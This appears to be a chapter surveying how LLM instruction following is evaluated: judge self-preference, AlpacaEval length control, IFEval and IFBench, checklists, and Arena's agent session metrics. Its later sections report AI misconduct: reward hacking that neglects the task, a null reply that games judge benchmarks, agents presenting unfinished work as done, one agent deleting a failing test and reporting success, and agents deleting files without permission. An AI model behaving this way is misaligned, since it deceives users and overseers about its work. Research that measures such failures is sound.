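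Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, raised another objection. A question that a judge answered badly is probably one it also finds hard to grade, so it might vote for any bad answer, whoever wrote it. They therefore replaced the judge's inferior answer with an inferior answer from another model and measured the difference:

self-preference = P(judge votes for its own inferior answer) − P(judge votes for another model's inferior answer)

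In both cases, the opponent is the same better answer. When Roytburg and colleagues applied this correction to the set-ups of four earlier papers, about half of the results lost statistical significance. One set-up used answers to AlpacaEval questions that Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) released with *Beyond the Surface*. In that set-up, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own inferior answers an average vote of 39.1%, only 6.8 points more than it gave other models' inferior answers. The difference disappeared for Qwen2.5 models with up to 3 billion parameters, but was 4.9 points at 7 billion, 9.2 at 14 billion and 11.9 at 32 billion.

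It therefore seems unsafe to assume that a more capable judge will be fairer to other models. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view with a different method in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*. They had 20 models choose between answers of nearly equal quality, such as two explanations of how to clean a showerhead with a bag of vinegar. More capable models did not generally show less self-preference, and some showed more. Having the judge compare the answers on one quality at a time reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. The study's weak point is that two other language models decided which answers were equal. Three human experts agreed with their sorting on 79.8% of deliberately difficult pairs.

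Evidence from late 2026 suggests that the bias persists. Arena (2026) reported in September that judge models choose their own responses 70% more often than people choose those responses. For example, if people chose a model's answer in 40% of battles, the model would choose it in 68%. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did. The two GPT judges showed the largest effect.

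*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), however, found no significant preference for a judge's own model family among the three families tested, after comparing judges with human raters and subtracting any preference that judges from other families shared. Studies probably disagree partly because they compare judges with different baselines. A judge that doesn't favor its own family may still differ from other judges because they are wrong, or from people because of tastes that all judges share. Results also depend on the measure. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Qwen 3.5 122B inflated its own scores more than almost any other judge, but its answers won only 30.2% of the time in its own rankings because they were so far behind the other models' answers.

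In most tests of a matched pair, neither model is the judge, so direct self-preference does not arise, but a related bias does. Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Preference Leakage* that judges favour models trained on text from the judge itself or from a related model. Vicuna-7B (selected) was trained on conversations written by GPT-4, which also graded it, so some of its score of 5.95 may reflect a resemblance to the judge.

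That resemblance cannot be the main reason Vicuna beats LLaMA. On MT-Bench, the win rates from human voters closely followed those from GPT-4, and Arena's voters, who had no tie to GPT-4, also strongly preferred Vicuna-13B to LLaMA-13B. The resemblance matters more for the size of the gap and for close comparisons between chat models trained on the outputs of different models. Testers can reduce the risk by choosing a judge from a company whose models weren't used in the training.

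### AlpacaEval's fixed opponent

AlpacaEval began as a quick test for the developers of Alpaca. It has 805 instructions, chosen to represent what people typed into Alpaca's public demonstration. The model under test answers each one once, and a judge compares the answer with one that a reference model wrote in advance. In the version that Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) describe in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, GPT-4 Turbo is both the reference and the judge. The judge gives a probability that the new answer is better, and the model's win rate is the average:

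win rate = 100 × average of P(judge prefers the model's answer to the reference answer)

A model that always writes answers as good as the reference would score 50%. The two answers appear in random order to control for position bias. The developers checked the judge against 20,000 human annotations, according to *RainbowPO* (2024).

Since GPT-4 Turbo grades its own answers in every comparison, self-preference could lower other models' scores. Dubois and colleagues tried two other judges, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large, on five models. Mistral Large's win rate rose from 32.7% to 45.5% when it judged itself, but all three judges ranked the five models in the same order. Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large both rated GPT-4 Turbo above themselves.

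AlpacaEval's developers originally did not correct for length, because people in their data also liked longer answers. This became a problem once AlpacaEval had a public leaderboard that companies wanted to top. Dubois and colleagues showed how easy the lack of a correction was to exploit. They added one sentence to the prompt, asking the models either to be concise or to give as much detail as possible.

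| Model | Normal | Concise | Detailed | Normal, length-controlled | Concise, length-controlled | Detailed, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.0 | 22.9 | 64.3 | 50.0 | 41.9 | 51.6 |
| Claude 2.1 | 15.7 | 9.2 | 24.4 | 25.3 | 18.2 | 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.2 | 7.4 | 12.8 | 19.3 | 15.8 | 22.0 |
| Alpaca-7B | 2.6 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 5.9 | 4.5 | 6.8 |

Without any correction for length, GPT-4 Turbo beat its own normal answers 64.3% of the time by writing more. Claude 2.1 also overtook GPT-4 Turbo when Claude was asked for detail and GPT-4 Turbo was asked to be brief.

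### Estimating the win rate at equal length

The three columns on the right of the table come from a regression. It estimates how often the judge would have preferred the model if its answers had been as long as the reference answers. Dubois and colleagues first fit a formula to the judge's actual preferences. For a model *m*, a reference model *b* and an instruction *x*, it is

P(judge prefers m) = logistic( θ_m − θ_b + φ × tanh( (L_m − L_b) / s ) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x )

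Here logistic(z) means 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), the same curve that the reward model and Arena's ratings use. The formula has three parts:

- θ_m − θ_b is the general difference in quality between the models.
- L_m and L_b are the lengths of the two answers, and *s* is the standard deviation of the difference. The tanh function levels off, so an answer that is already much longer gains little from growing further. The number φ measures how strongly length affects the judge's choices for this model.
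- γ_x is the difficulty of the instruction, and the ψ terms allow models to respond differently to difficulty.

The second step is to set the length term to zero and average over the instructions:

length-controlled win rate = 100 × average of logistic( θ_m − θ_b + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x )

Suppose a model is somewhat weaker than the reference, with a quality difference of −0.5, and its answer is one standard deviation longer. If φ is 1 and the difficulty term is zero, the length term adds tanh(1), or 0.76. The total is 0.26, which gives the model a 56% chance of winning. Without the length term, its chance is 38%.

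Dubois and colleagues estimate each instruction's difficulty once, using all the models, and then fit the remaining parameters separately for each model, so adding a model doesn't change the existing scores. The method resembles the style control that Arena uses for public votes, but it corrects only for length.

On the leaderboard of March 2024, the correction raised a 2023 version of GPT-4 by 20 places and lowered Guanaco-13B, a chat model built on LLaMA, by 12. Open models trained with RLHF lost the most places, which fits the suspicion that some developers had tuned their models to score higher with the judge by giving long answers. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, an improvement that is plausible but uncertain (p = 0.07).

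The correction can also create errors. Dubois and colleagues took answers from GPT-4 and cut nearly all of them to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the reference and about as long. The uncorrected win rate was 3.7%. The regression attributed the losses to the answers' short length and raised the win rate to 25.9%. A penalty on large values of φ reduced this to 12.2%, more than three times the uncorrected figure.

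A base model could produce the same pattern by accident. It might stop after a few words on some instructions and run on for pages on others, and do well only when its answer happened to be a normal length. The regression would then attribute to length the losses that came from failing to answer. A comparison at equal length, like style control, would hide part of what tuning teaches a base model.

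### A reply that ignores the question

Judge models can be manipulated, which is a more serious weakness than their bias toward long answers. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) tested a "null model" that gave the same useless reply to every instruction. It achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval and scored 9.55 on MT-Bench, above GPT-4's 8.99. The researchers warned that cheats could use a language model to write less obvious replies, and they called for benchmarks to add defences.

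The result matters most for public leaderboards, where a company has something to gain from a high score. It does not explain LLaMA's loss to Vicuna, because Vicuna's developers trained it on ordinary conversations and its answers also did well with human voters. It shows that a language model's grades can match people's judgments on ordinary answers but differ from them on unusual ones. Testers should read some of the answers before trusting a surprisingly high score.

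### Harder prompts, and which benchmarks scored base models

By 2023, GPT-4 averaged almost nine out of ten on MT-Bench, so better models could not score much higher. Two later benchmarks still use a language model as the judge, but their prompts are harder and come from real users. Arena-Hard takes its 500 prompts from Arena, and WildBench uses tasks that people gave chatbots.

Hard prompts separate strong chat models better than easy ones, which produce too many near ties. Chiang and colleagues found GPT-4 and Llama-2-70b-chat almost level on film recommendations but far apart on programming games. A benchmark of film recommendations would therefore need far more prompts to rank them reliably. But ordinary requests already separate a base model from its chat version, and both may fail on very hard prompts.

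The MT-Bench results above include the base models LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B. Dubois and colleagues describe AlpacaEval as a benchmark for instruction-tuned models, and the top 15 and bottom five entries they print from its leaderboard are all tuned. In their experiment with Arena training data, Singh and colleagues used Arena-Hard to compare different ways of tuning one base model, but they gave no score for the base model itself.

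A strong fixed opponent is a poor choice for measuring base models. Alpaca-7B, a tuned model, won only 2.6% of its comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo. LLaMA-7B would probably score below that, where even a large improvement in its answers might move the win rate by less than a point. A tester could instead use Alpaca-7B's answers as the reference. LLaMA-7B's win rate could then fall anywhere between 0% and 50%, a wide enough range to show whether a better prompt helped.

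## Instructions whose fulfilment a program can check: IFEval and IFBench

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark built around instructions that a program can check, for example by counting the commas in an answer. Such checks are more reliable than asking a judge model whether the answer is good. IFEval measures how well a model obeys explicit instructions, but not whether anyone would like the result.

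### How IFEval scores a reply

IFEval has 541 prompts, each with one to three checkable instructions. The 25 types of instruction include writing in lowercase, using no commas, replying in JSON, using a keyword a certain number of times and ending with an exact phrase. Zhou and colleagues attached randomly chosen instructions to simple tasks, used a language model to remove illogical combinations and reword the rest, then checked every prompt by hand.

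The *strict* check tests the reply exactly as written, so it can fail a reply that most people would pass. If the user wants an email to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that line in bold, the asterisks that mark bold text prevent a match. The *loose* check tests eight versions of the reply: the original, and every combination of removing the asterisks, the first line and the last line. The reply passes if any version passes. This allows for an opening like "Sure, here it is:", but it can also pass a reply that exceeds a word limit until the program removes a line.

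IFEval reports the share of instructions a model follows and the share of prompts in which it follows every instruction. Suppose a test has two prompts. The first asks for a title, at least 300 words and no commas, and the model writes a title and reaches the length but uses a comma. The second asks for only lowercase letters, and the model complies. The model has followed three of the four instructions (75%), but it has followed every instruction in only one of the two prompts (50%).

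IFEval gives each model four scores, because it applies two checks (strict and loose) and counts results in two ways (per prompt and per instruction). GPT-4's scores ranged from 76.9% (strict, per prompt) to 85.4% (loose, per instruction) for the same replies. PaLM 2 S, a smaller Google model, scored 43.1% and 59.1% on those measures. IFEval scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same measure.

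The program checks only the instructions it can verify. In one prompt, the user asks who built the first artificial ice rink, where and in what year, and sets a limit of 487 words. Only the word limit counts towards the score, so a short reply with the wrong name would pass.

### What a base model's score means

A base model could pass the ice-rink prompt by writing three more questions about ice rinks and stopping. It could also meet other instructions by accident, since a model that repeats the prompt will often include the required keywords, and one that rambles will reach a minimum length. Some instructions are much harder to meet by chance, such as putting the whole reply in JSON or writing nothing after a set closing phrase. A base model's IFEval score therefore reflects both instruction following and chance. A tester could estimate the effect of chance by checking each reply against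 the instructions from a different prompt.

The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models, tested base and chat models on IFEval. According to Hugging Face's *Leaderboards documentation*, it used the strict check, included no solved examples in the prompt, and applied a chat template only to instruction-tuned models, so base models received the bare prompt.

The base model Qwen2-72B scored 38.24 on IFEval, according to a Hugging Face discussion thread. Flanua, the user who opened the thread, thought this extremely low for a chat model, and someone replied that it was not one. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) lists leaderboard scores of 79% for the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, 50% for Llama-2-70b-chat, 40% for Llama-2-7b-chat and 24% for Dolly-v2-12b, an early tuned model. Qwen2-72B was therefore about level with Llama-2-7b-chat and well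 ahead of Dolly-v2-12b. These are not matched pairs, but they show that a low IFEval score is not enough to identify a base model.

Base models may score lower than chat models partly for reasons that have little to do with particular instructions. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) measured several base models on IFEval before and after reinforcement learning on about 8,000 mathematics problems. Their scores rose significantly, even though the problems were not about formatting. One plausible reason is that the models had learned to treat a prompt as something to answer.

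IFEval and preference tests can also rank two tuned versions of the same base model differently. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, Han and Huang (2026) tuned one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on a full set of instructions with answers from GPT-4, and another on a selected tenth of that set. The copy tuned on the selected tenth scored higher on MT-Bench (4.88 against 4.30) and MMLU (63.5 against 61.8) but lower on IFEval (42.4 against 48.8). The full set also led to higher IFEval scores in the study's three other combinations of model and training set. Han and Huang conclude that instruction following depends more on the amount and coverage of the data than on its quality. However, every model went through its data three times, so using the full set also meant about ten times as much training.

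### IFBench and the drop in scores

By 2026, IFEval no longer separated strong chat models well. Across 66 models in *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs* (2026), IFEval scores ranged from 56.7% to 95.1%, the narrowest range of the four benchmarks in the study. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the same models scored from 16.9% to 90.3%.

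Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues suspected that developers had trained their models on IFEval's 25 types of instruction, so they built IFBench (*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, 2025), which has 300 prompts and 58 new types. The tasks come from unreleased conversations between users and ChatGPT, and people checked that each instruction suited its task. One instruction requires twice as many statements as questions, and another allows only words whose lengths are prime numbers.

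Models scored much lower on IFBench than on IFEval. The chat version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 74.7% on IFEval and 31.3% on IFBench, and even GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, leading models in early 2025, scored below 50% on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting, meaning that the models had learned IFEval's instructions rather than a general skill. But the team also chose IFBench's instructions partly for their difficulty, and even a model that hasn't overfitted could fail at a task such as writing only in words of prime length.

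A separate experiment gives more direct evidence of overfitting. Pyatkin and colleagues trained models on IFEval's own instruction types but used different numbers in training than in the test, such as a limit of 20 to 40 sentences in training and 1 to 20 in the test. These models consistently scored lower than models trained on the same range as the test. Models trained on a wider range that included the test range did as well as those trained on the test range alone, and often better.

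IFBench has stayed difficult for longer than most benchmarks. Ai2, which developed it, quotes an evaluator at the testing company Artificial Analysis who says new frontier models still do not always do well on it. Ettinger and colleagues report that Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct scored 39.7%, higher than the Qwen 3 model of the same size.

### Training base models on checkable instructions

The program that checks a reply can also supply the reward for reinforcement learning. Pyatkin and colleagues combined IFEval's 25 instruction types with 29 new ones that do not appear in IFBench. They attached several instructions to each training task and rewarded the model for each one it followed. They trained three base models and a chat model from each family this way.

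The table gives the scores before and after this training. For the Llama 3.1 family, the chat model is the Tülu 3 8B checkpoint after *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which tunes a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

| Starting model | IFEval before | IFEval after | IFBench before | IFBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (base) | – | 88.2 | – | 54.1 |
| Tülu 3 8B DPO (chat) | 81.1 | 92.2 | 25.2 | 44.6 |
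| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | – | 87.8 | – | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct (chat) | 74.7 | 89.1 | 31.3 | 45.9 |
| OLMo 2 (base) | – | 70.4 | – | 46.6 |
| OLMo 2 Instruct (chat) | 61.7 | 74.5 | 16.7 | 44.6 |

The dashes are in the original table. Pyatkin and colleagues say that untrained base models cannot be evaluated because they have no chat template. Leaving them out was a choice of method, since the Open LLM Leaderboard evaluated base models with the bare prompt.

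After training, the models that started as base models trailed their chat counterparts by one to four points on IFEval and led by two to nearly ten on IFBench. The Llama model scored 88.2 on IFEval, above the 80.4 that *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports for Meta's own 8-billion-parameter chat model. A base model can evidently learn to follow precise instructions without first being trained as an assistant.

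The base models' lead on IFBench may come from reasoning rather than from starting with a base model. Pyatkin and colleagues gave the base models a template that told them to think before answering and allowed them up to 10,240 tokens in training, while the chat models used their own templates and had 2,048 tokens. They didn't train a chat model with the reasoning template and the larger token limit, so the effect of the starting model remains unknown.

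The lead also depends on the form of the test. In one version of IFBench, the model sees a task and a finished answer, then rewrites the answer to meet an instruction. In a set of runs trained only on single-turn prompts, the model that started from base Qwen2.5-7B beat the one that started from the chat version on the ordinary test, 55.8 to 45.9. It lost on the rewriting test, 50.0 to 71.7, probably because earlier tuning on conversations helped the chat version use the previous turns.

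Although the trained models were no longer base models, they were not good assistants. The one built on base Qwen2.5-7B scored 87.8 on IFEval, but it won only 1.1% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval and scored 15.3% on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics. Tülu 3 DPO scored lower on IFEval but won 33.5% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval and solved 84.3% of the GSM8K problems. Its AlpacaEval win rate fell to 21.3% after it was trained on checkable instructions.

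### Obeying the instruction and neglecting the task

*Reward hacking*, in which a model earns its reward without doing what the trainers wanted, explains some of the low AlpacaEval scores. In one training example, the user asks what price cut would maximise a flower shop's profit, and requests at least 972 words, several keywords and six highlighted sections. The trained model wrote the keywords in bold over and over and never mentioned a price.

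Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward model that scored the whole answer. A reply that met some of its instructions received a bonus if the reward model scored it well and a penalty if not. Tülu's AlpacaEval win rate recovered to 31.6%, but its IFBench score fell to 30, erasing most of the improvement on IFBench.

*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) found similar neglect in frontier models. Three judge models rated how well each IFBench reply answered the request, disregarding the added instruction. Models that met more instructions tended to write worse answers. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 9.33 out of 10 for explaining a topic when it received the request alone. When the user also wanted exactly five numbers in the reply, it wrote "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which met the instruction but scored 2.00 for quality. Artificial Analysis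 rates instruction following by IFBench's instruction scores alone, so a model can score lower there if it prioritizes a useful answer over the added instruction.

Some instructions unavoidably lower the quality of a response, such as explaining relativity with each word beginning with the next letter of the alphabet. But training on checkable instructions can also make responses worse when the instruction leaves room for a good one. Before such training, Qwen3-1.7B gave a sound explanation of a computer function while following a user's instruction to repeat no word more than five times. After training, it replied only "config", which also met the instruction.

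The remedy that Yoon and colleagues propose, called CALIF, uses the original model's probabilities to judge whether a reply still fits the request. For a reply *y* with *n* tokens, it calculates

ℓ(y) = (1/n) Σ log P(yⱼ | request without the added instructions, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁)

A bare "config" is an unlikely reply to a request for an explanation, so its ℓ is low. Before training, the original model answers each request once with the added instructions and once without them. Those two answers normally set a lower and an upper limit for ℓ. During training, the reward depends on where a new reply falls:

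- Below the lower limit, the model gets the ordinary reward for the instructions it met.
- Between the limits, it gets a bonus of 0.1 as well, provided it met at least one instruction.
- Above the upper limit, it gets nothing.

The upper limit prevents another kind of cheating. When Yoon and colleagues simply rewarded a high ℓ, Qwen3-1.7B learned to write long, repetitive text, which is easy to predict. Its average reply grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and its quality score fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

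The next table averages the IFBench results over five set-ups, using models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training | Prompts with all instructions met | Answer quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 4.51 |
| Reward for instructions only | 44.9% | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.6% | 4.59 |

CALIF preserved answer quality but lost more than half of the gain in instruction following. On three other benchmarks, where a judge checks broader requirements, it improved on the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons, compared with 14 for the ordinary reward. The IFBench quality scores come from one judge model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Human ratings would make them more convincing, although judging the one-word replies takes little expertise.

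### LIFT puts the task into the score

In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) introduced LIFT-Bench, which rewards content as well as formatting. In each of its 784 tasks, the model drafts a document on a topic. Most tasks include an outline, and each instruction applies to one section. For example, in a document about the Ice Hockey World Championships, the history section has to be in German, use the word "tournament" at least three times and describe the first official tournament. A program checks the word count, and a judge model checks the content. Following the outline counts for 10% of the score and the other instructions for 90%, so a document that meets every formatting rule but has no useful content should score close to zero.

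The table shows average scores for nine leading or recent models. In the tasks without an outline, every instruction applies to the whole document, as in IFEval.

| Model | With outline | Without outline | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
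| Qwen3.8 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

GPT-5 nano, a small model, scores as well as GPT-5.5 without an outline but far worse with one. As the number of instructions per section rises, its scores drop steeply, while GPT-5.5's drop only slightly. Agreement with human annotators was 0.73 F1, where 1 is perfect, so the judge may distort smaller differences.

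Goldstein and colleagues also compared training on LIFT's tasks with training on IFTrain, the instruction set that Pyatkin and colleagues released. They call their starting model, Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, but its initial IFEval score of 71.2% suggests that it was the chat version. Training on IFTrain shortened the model's median reply to held-out prompts from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 steps and to 18 after 390. Some replies contained only the required words. Training on LIFT's tasks did not have this effect, even when the prompts had no outline and looked much like IFTrain's.

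However, LIFT training did little to improve instruction following on other benchmarks. It raised the LIFT-Bench score from 42.3% to 82.2%, but raised the IFEval and IFBench scores by only about one point each. On two other benchmarks with broader requirements, it raised scores by 0.9 and 0.3 points, while IFTrain lowered them by 1.8 and 0.8. Scoring the content seems to prevent the worst neglect of the task, but these results are weak evidence that it teaches a general skill.

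### When the habits of tuning get in the way

Tuning can also make some instructions harder to follow. The people who write training answers usually format them neatly, get the facts right and add comments to code. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tests models on requests for the opposite. Its 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, fall into eight types. In one, the user wants ten pieces of fitness advice without a list or separate paragraphs. In another, the model must answer ten easy questions and get exactly five right. Judge models mark the replies. Zhang and colleagues raised the judges' accuracy from 88% to 98% by choosing the best judge and prompt for each type of question.

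OpenAI's o3 had the highest English score, 75.7%. The chat model Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct scored 40.3% and ranked 15th, although it ranked 5th on IFEval. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored zero in English on the questions that called for deliberate mistakes. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to habits learned in supervised fine-tuning. The results are consistent with that explanation, but they tested no base models, so they could not compare replies before and after tuning. A base model might have weaker habits and still score badly because it does not answer at all.

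Models that reason at length before answering usually did better. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored 54.2% in English, about 14 points more than the Instruct version. But it did much worse than the Instruct version on questions with a hidden flaw. In one, two workshops assemble 36 and 40 televisions a day, and the user asks for the total after 20 days. The answer is 1,520, but the options run from 1,516 to 1,519, so a good reply would point out that none of them is right. On such questions, the reasoning version scored 5.9% and the Instruct version 34.8%, and the smaller Qwen3-30B pair showed the same pattern. Training that rewards a model for reaching an expected answer may make it less likely to reject a flawed question.

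## Checklists and session records that test whether the user was served

Word counts don't measure whether a reply was useful, and a single vote for one of two answers doesn't record why the voter chose it. Evaluators have tried to get around this by splitting a request into several yes-or-no questions and marking the reply on each. They have also observed whether people correct the model, complain or give up when they use it for real work.

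### Splitting a request into requirements

Goldstein and colleagues describe InFoBench, a 2024 benchmark, as breaking 500 instructions into 2,250 yes-or-no requirements, some of them about content. Each instruction has an average of 4.5 requirements. The simplest score is the share of requirements that a reply meets.

The Federal Reserve dialogue shows how this works. The user had asked how the central bank's bond purchases affect daily life and wanted three examples. Someone might write the following checklist for that request and mark the two replies like this:

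| Requirement | LLaMA-13B (base) | Vicuna-13B (chat) |
|---|---|---|
| Does the reply give three examples? | Yes | Yes |
| Does each example concern ordinary people's lives? | No | Yes |
| Does the reply explain how the purchases lead to each effect? | No | Yes |
| Does it get the direction of each effect right? | No | No |
| Share met | 25% | 75% |

Vicuna's reply does better on the checklist, as it did in GPT-4's judgment. The checklist also records the mistake about interest rates that GPT-4 missed, but only because someone included the fourth question and the marker knew some economics.

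A checklist also misses faults that nobody listed. A base model that kept writing after a good answer would lose no points on the four questions above, so an evaluator who wants to include base models should add a question about whether the reply stops once the answer is complete.

A plain average also treats every requirement as equally important. In the table above, the fourth question matters far more to a borrower than the first. CF-Bench, a set of 1,000 Chinese prompts, addresses this by ranking the requirements in each checklist by priority. But the evaluator still chooses the ranking, and the user might rank the requirements differently.

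### How marking errors affect the score

Narrow questions are probably easier to mark than a whole answer, but judge models still get some of them wrong. Suppose a judge gives the wrong mark 10% of the time, whether the right mark is yes or no. With an error rate *e*, the measured share of requirements is then

measured share = e + (1 − 2e) × true share

If each requirement had a 10% chance of being misjudged, whether or not the reply met it, true shares of 25% and 75% of requirements met would be measured as 30% and 70%. A 50-point gap between a base model and a chat model would shrink to 40 points, but their order would stay the same. Errors distort results more when a reply must meet every requirement to pass. If the errors are independent, a perfect reply would pass 53% of the time on a prompt with six requirements and 35% of the time on a prompt with ten.

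Real errors are unlikely to affect both models equally. A judge biased toward fluent prose will mark more checklist items as met for the chat model, which would widen the gap between the two scores. ComplexBench, which has 1,150 instructions written by people, limits this problem by checking some requirements with rules and the others with GPT-4.

Checklists are most useful for finding out where models fail. LIFT-Bench ties requirements to sections of a document, so Goldstein and colleagues could keep the number of requirements in one section fixed while adding more elsewhere. With each increase, the section's score fell by about 5.5% for GPT-5 nano, by 1.5% for GPT-5.5 and by 0.4% for Kimi K3. Requirements in other sections were making GPT-5 nano miss the ones in this section. Its score also fell more when the added requirements needed a judge than when a program could check them.

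The leading models mostly covered the requested content, but their scores varied more on lists, tables and code. On code snippets, Kimi K3 scored 0.98, while the three other frontier models in that comparison scored between 0.73 and 0.83. Models with similar averages can therefore fail a user in different ways, which a single win rate would not show.

### AdvancedIF and MultiChallenge

AdvancedIF has 1,645 prompts, with an average of six to ten expert-written criteria each. The prompts include multi-turn conversations and standing instructions from an application's developer. Having experts write the criteria makes a checklist more likely to reflect what a user would want, but it is expensive, and outsiders cannot easily extend the benchmark. According to Goldstein and colleagues, its makers have also kept their training data and the model that grades the replies private, so an outside tester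 has to use a different grader and may get different scores.

AdvancedIF also used such criteria as a training reward, and the trained models improved on other instruction-following benchmarks. This is some evidence that the criteria capture a general skill. Training on IFTrain lowered a model's score on AdvancedIF, so the benchmark can also detect a model that has learned to satisfy a checker at the expense of the task.

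MultiChallenge, which the data company Scale AI released in 2025, tests whether a model in a long conversation still obeys an instruction from an early turn, uses details the user mentioned in passing, keeps track of successive versions of a document, and stays consistent with what it said before. If a user mentions being vegetarian and several turns later asks for a dinner menu, a good reply leaves out meat without a reminder. The judge model gets a question written for each conversation, so it does not have to work out what the earlier turns required. When the benchmark came out, every frontier model scored below 50%, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 41.4%. Those models are now several generations old, so the scores are little guide to current models.

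In all of these benchmarks, someone other than the user decides what the user wanted. That works when a request has clear demands, but less well when people discover what they want only after seeing a first attempt, as they often do on longer jobs.

### What users do while an agent works

In June 2026 Arena, a site known for having people vote between anonymous models, began ranking models as *agents*, systems that carry out a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line. In one week people brought the agents about 160,000 tasks from their own work, of which 17.5% were writing code and 10.8% were research. Sessions averaged 16.5 tool calls.

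Arena does not ask these users to compare two answers. It started with five signals taken from the record of each session:

- *Confirmed success* is the user's last click on an approve or disapprove button for a task.
- *Praise against complaint* counts remarks such as "looks great" or "this is broken", and a task succeeds if praise outnumbers complaints.
- *Steerability* is whether the agent carries out a correction, such as "no, do X instead", to the user's satisfaction.
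- *Bash recovery* is how many further commands the agent needs after one of its own commands fails. (Bash is a common command-line program.)
- *Tool hallucination* is an attempt to use a tool that does not exist.

The first three come from the user and the last two from the computer the agent uses. Each source catches some problems that the other misses. A user may not notice that an agent has invented a tool, and a reader can't tell from a log of commands that the finished spreadsheet answers the wrong question.

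Comparing such records would be misleading if people chose their own models, since a model popular with programmers would get harder tasks. Arena therefore assigns the model at random and estimates, for each signal,

effect of a model = average outcome with that model − average outcome over all models, equally weighted

If three models succeed on 70%, 60% and 50% of tasks, their effects are +10, 0 and −10 points. Arena gives recent sessions more weight. The first leaderboard ranked models by the average of their five effects.

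### Why Arena redefined steerability

The original steerability signal covered only what happened after a user corrected the agent. Suppose that in 100 turns model A makes ten mistakes that users point out, and fixes eight, while model B makes two and fixes one. Model A would score 80% and model B 50%, though most people would much rather work with B. Arena changed the definition on 30 September 2026, explaining that models that made more mistakes had more chances to pass, while getting things right the first time earned no credit.

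The new version scores every turn that can be judged, whether or not the user had to correct anything. If the score were just the share of turns that needed no correction, A would score 90% and B 98%. Arena's score also penalises repeated corrections more heavily than a single one that the agent deals with at once. The newest frontier models need fewer corrections than others, which the old signal did not show.

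Random assignment could not have prevented the error. It gives models similar users and tasks, but the old signal covered only the moments after a mistake, and those moments differed between models. A model that makes few mistakes may well make them on its hardest tasks, where they are also the hardest to fix.

Bash recovery had the same fault, and Arena replaced it on 12 October. Sessions without a failed command had not counted, and any successful command after a failure had counted as a recovery, even if it was unrelated to the problem. The new signal, *bash reliability*, is the number of failures per command. Arena also replaced its rules for detecting failures, which had sometimes flagged searches that correctly found nothing and had missed errors inside chains of commands, with a judge model that assesses what each command was for and why it failed. Many models changed rank as a result,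 which suggests that some of the earlier ranking came from how the signal was defined.

The revised signals still depend on users noticing mistakes. Most people first hand over a whole job, then take back some control after seeing the first result, so they check at least then. But an agent whose errors are hard to spot will get few corrections, and under the new definition that counts in its favour.

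### Failures the user may never see

Arena found that agents usually cover every part of a multi-part request, and when they fall short, they typically leave one part incomplete. More rarely, they present the incomplete work as finished, which Arena calls "bluffing". A user who believes the work is finished may well click "approve".

In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), Selena Zhang and the Docent team at Transluce, an AI research organisation, report that agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. In one session, a user wanted a set of software tests updated. The agent could not get one test to work, so it deleted that test. It mentioned the deletion in its private reasoning, but its summary to the user listed the tests as converted, with a green tick.

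On 8 October 2026, Arena launched the Alignment Index, which ranks models on failures of this kind. "Alignment" here means acting in line with what people intend, which differs from its sense in "aligned chat model", so an aligned chat model can do badly on the index. The index covers failures such as unauthorized actions, false attribution (presumably crediting a statement or decision to the wrong source) and deceptive completion, which is close to bluffing. The first edition (Arena, 2026) compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the best, and newer generations generally did better than older ones. Even frontier models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks that they had not run.

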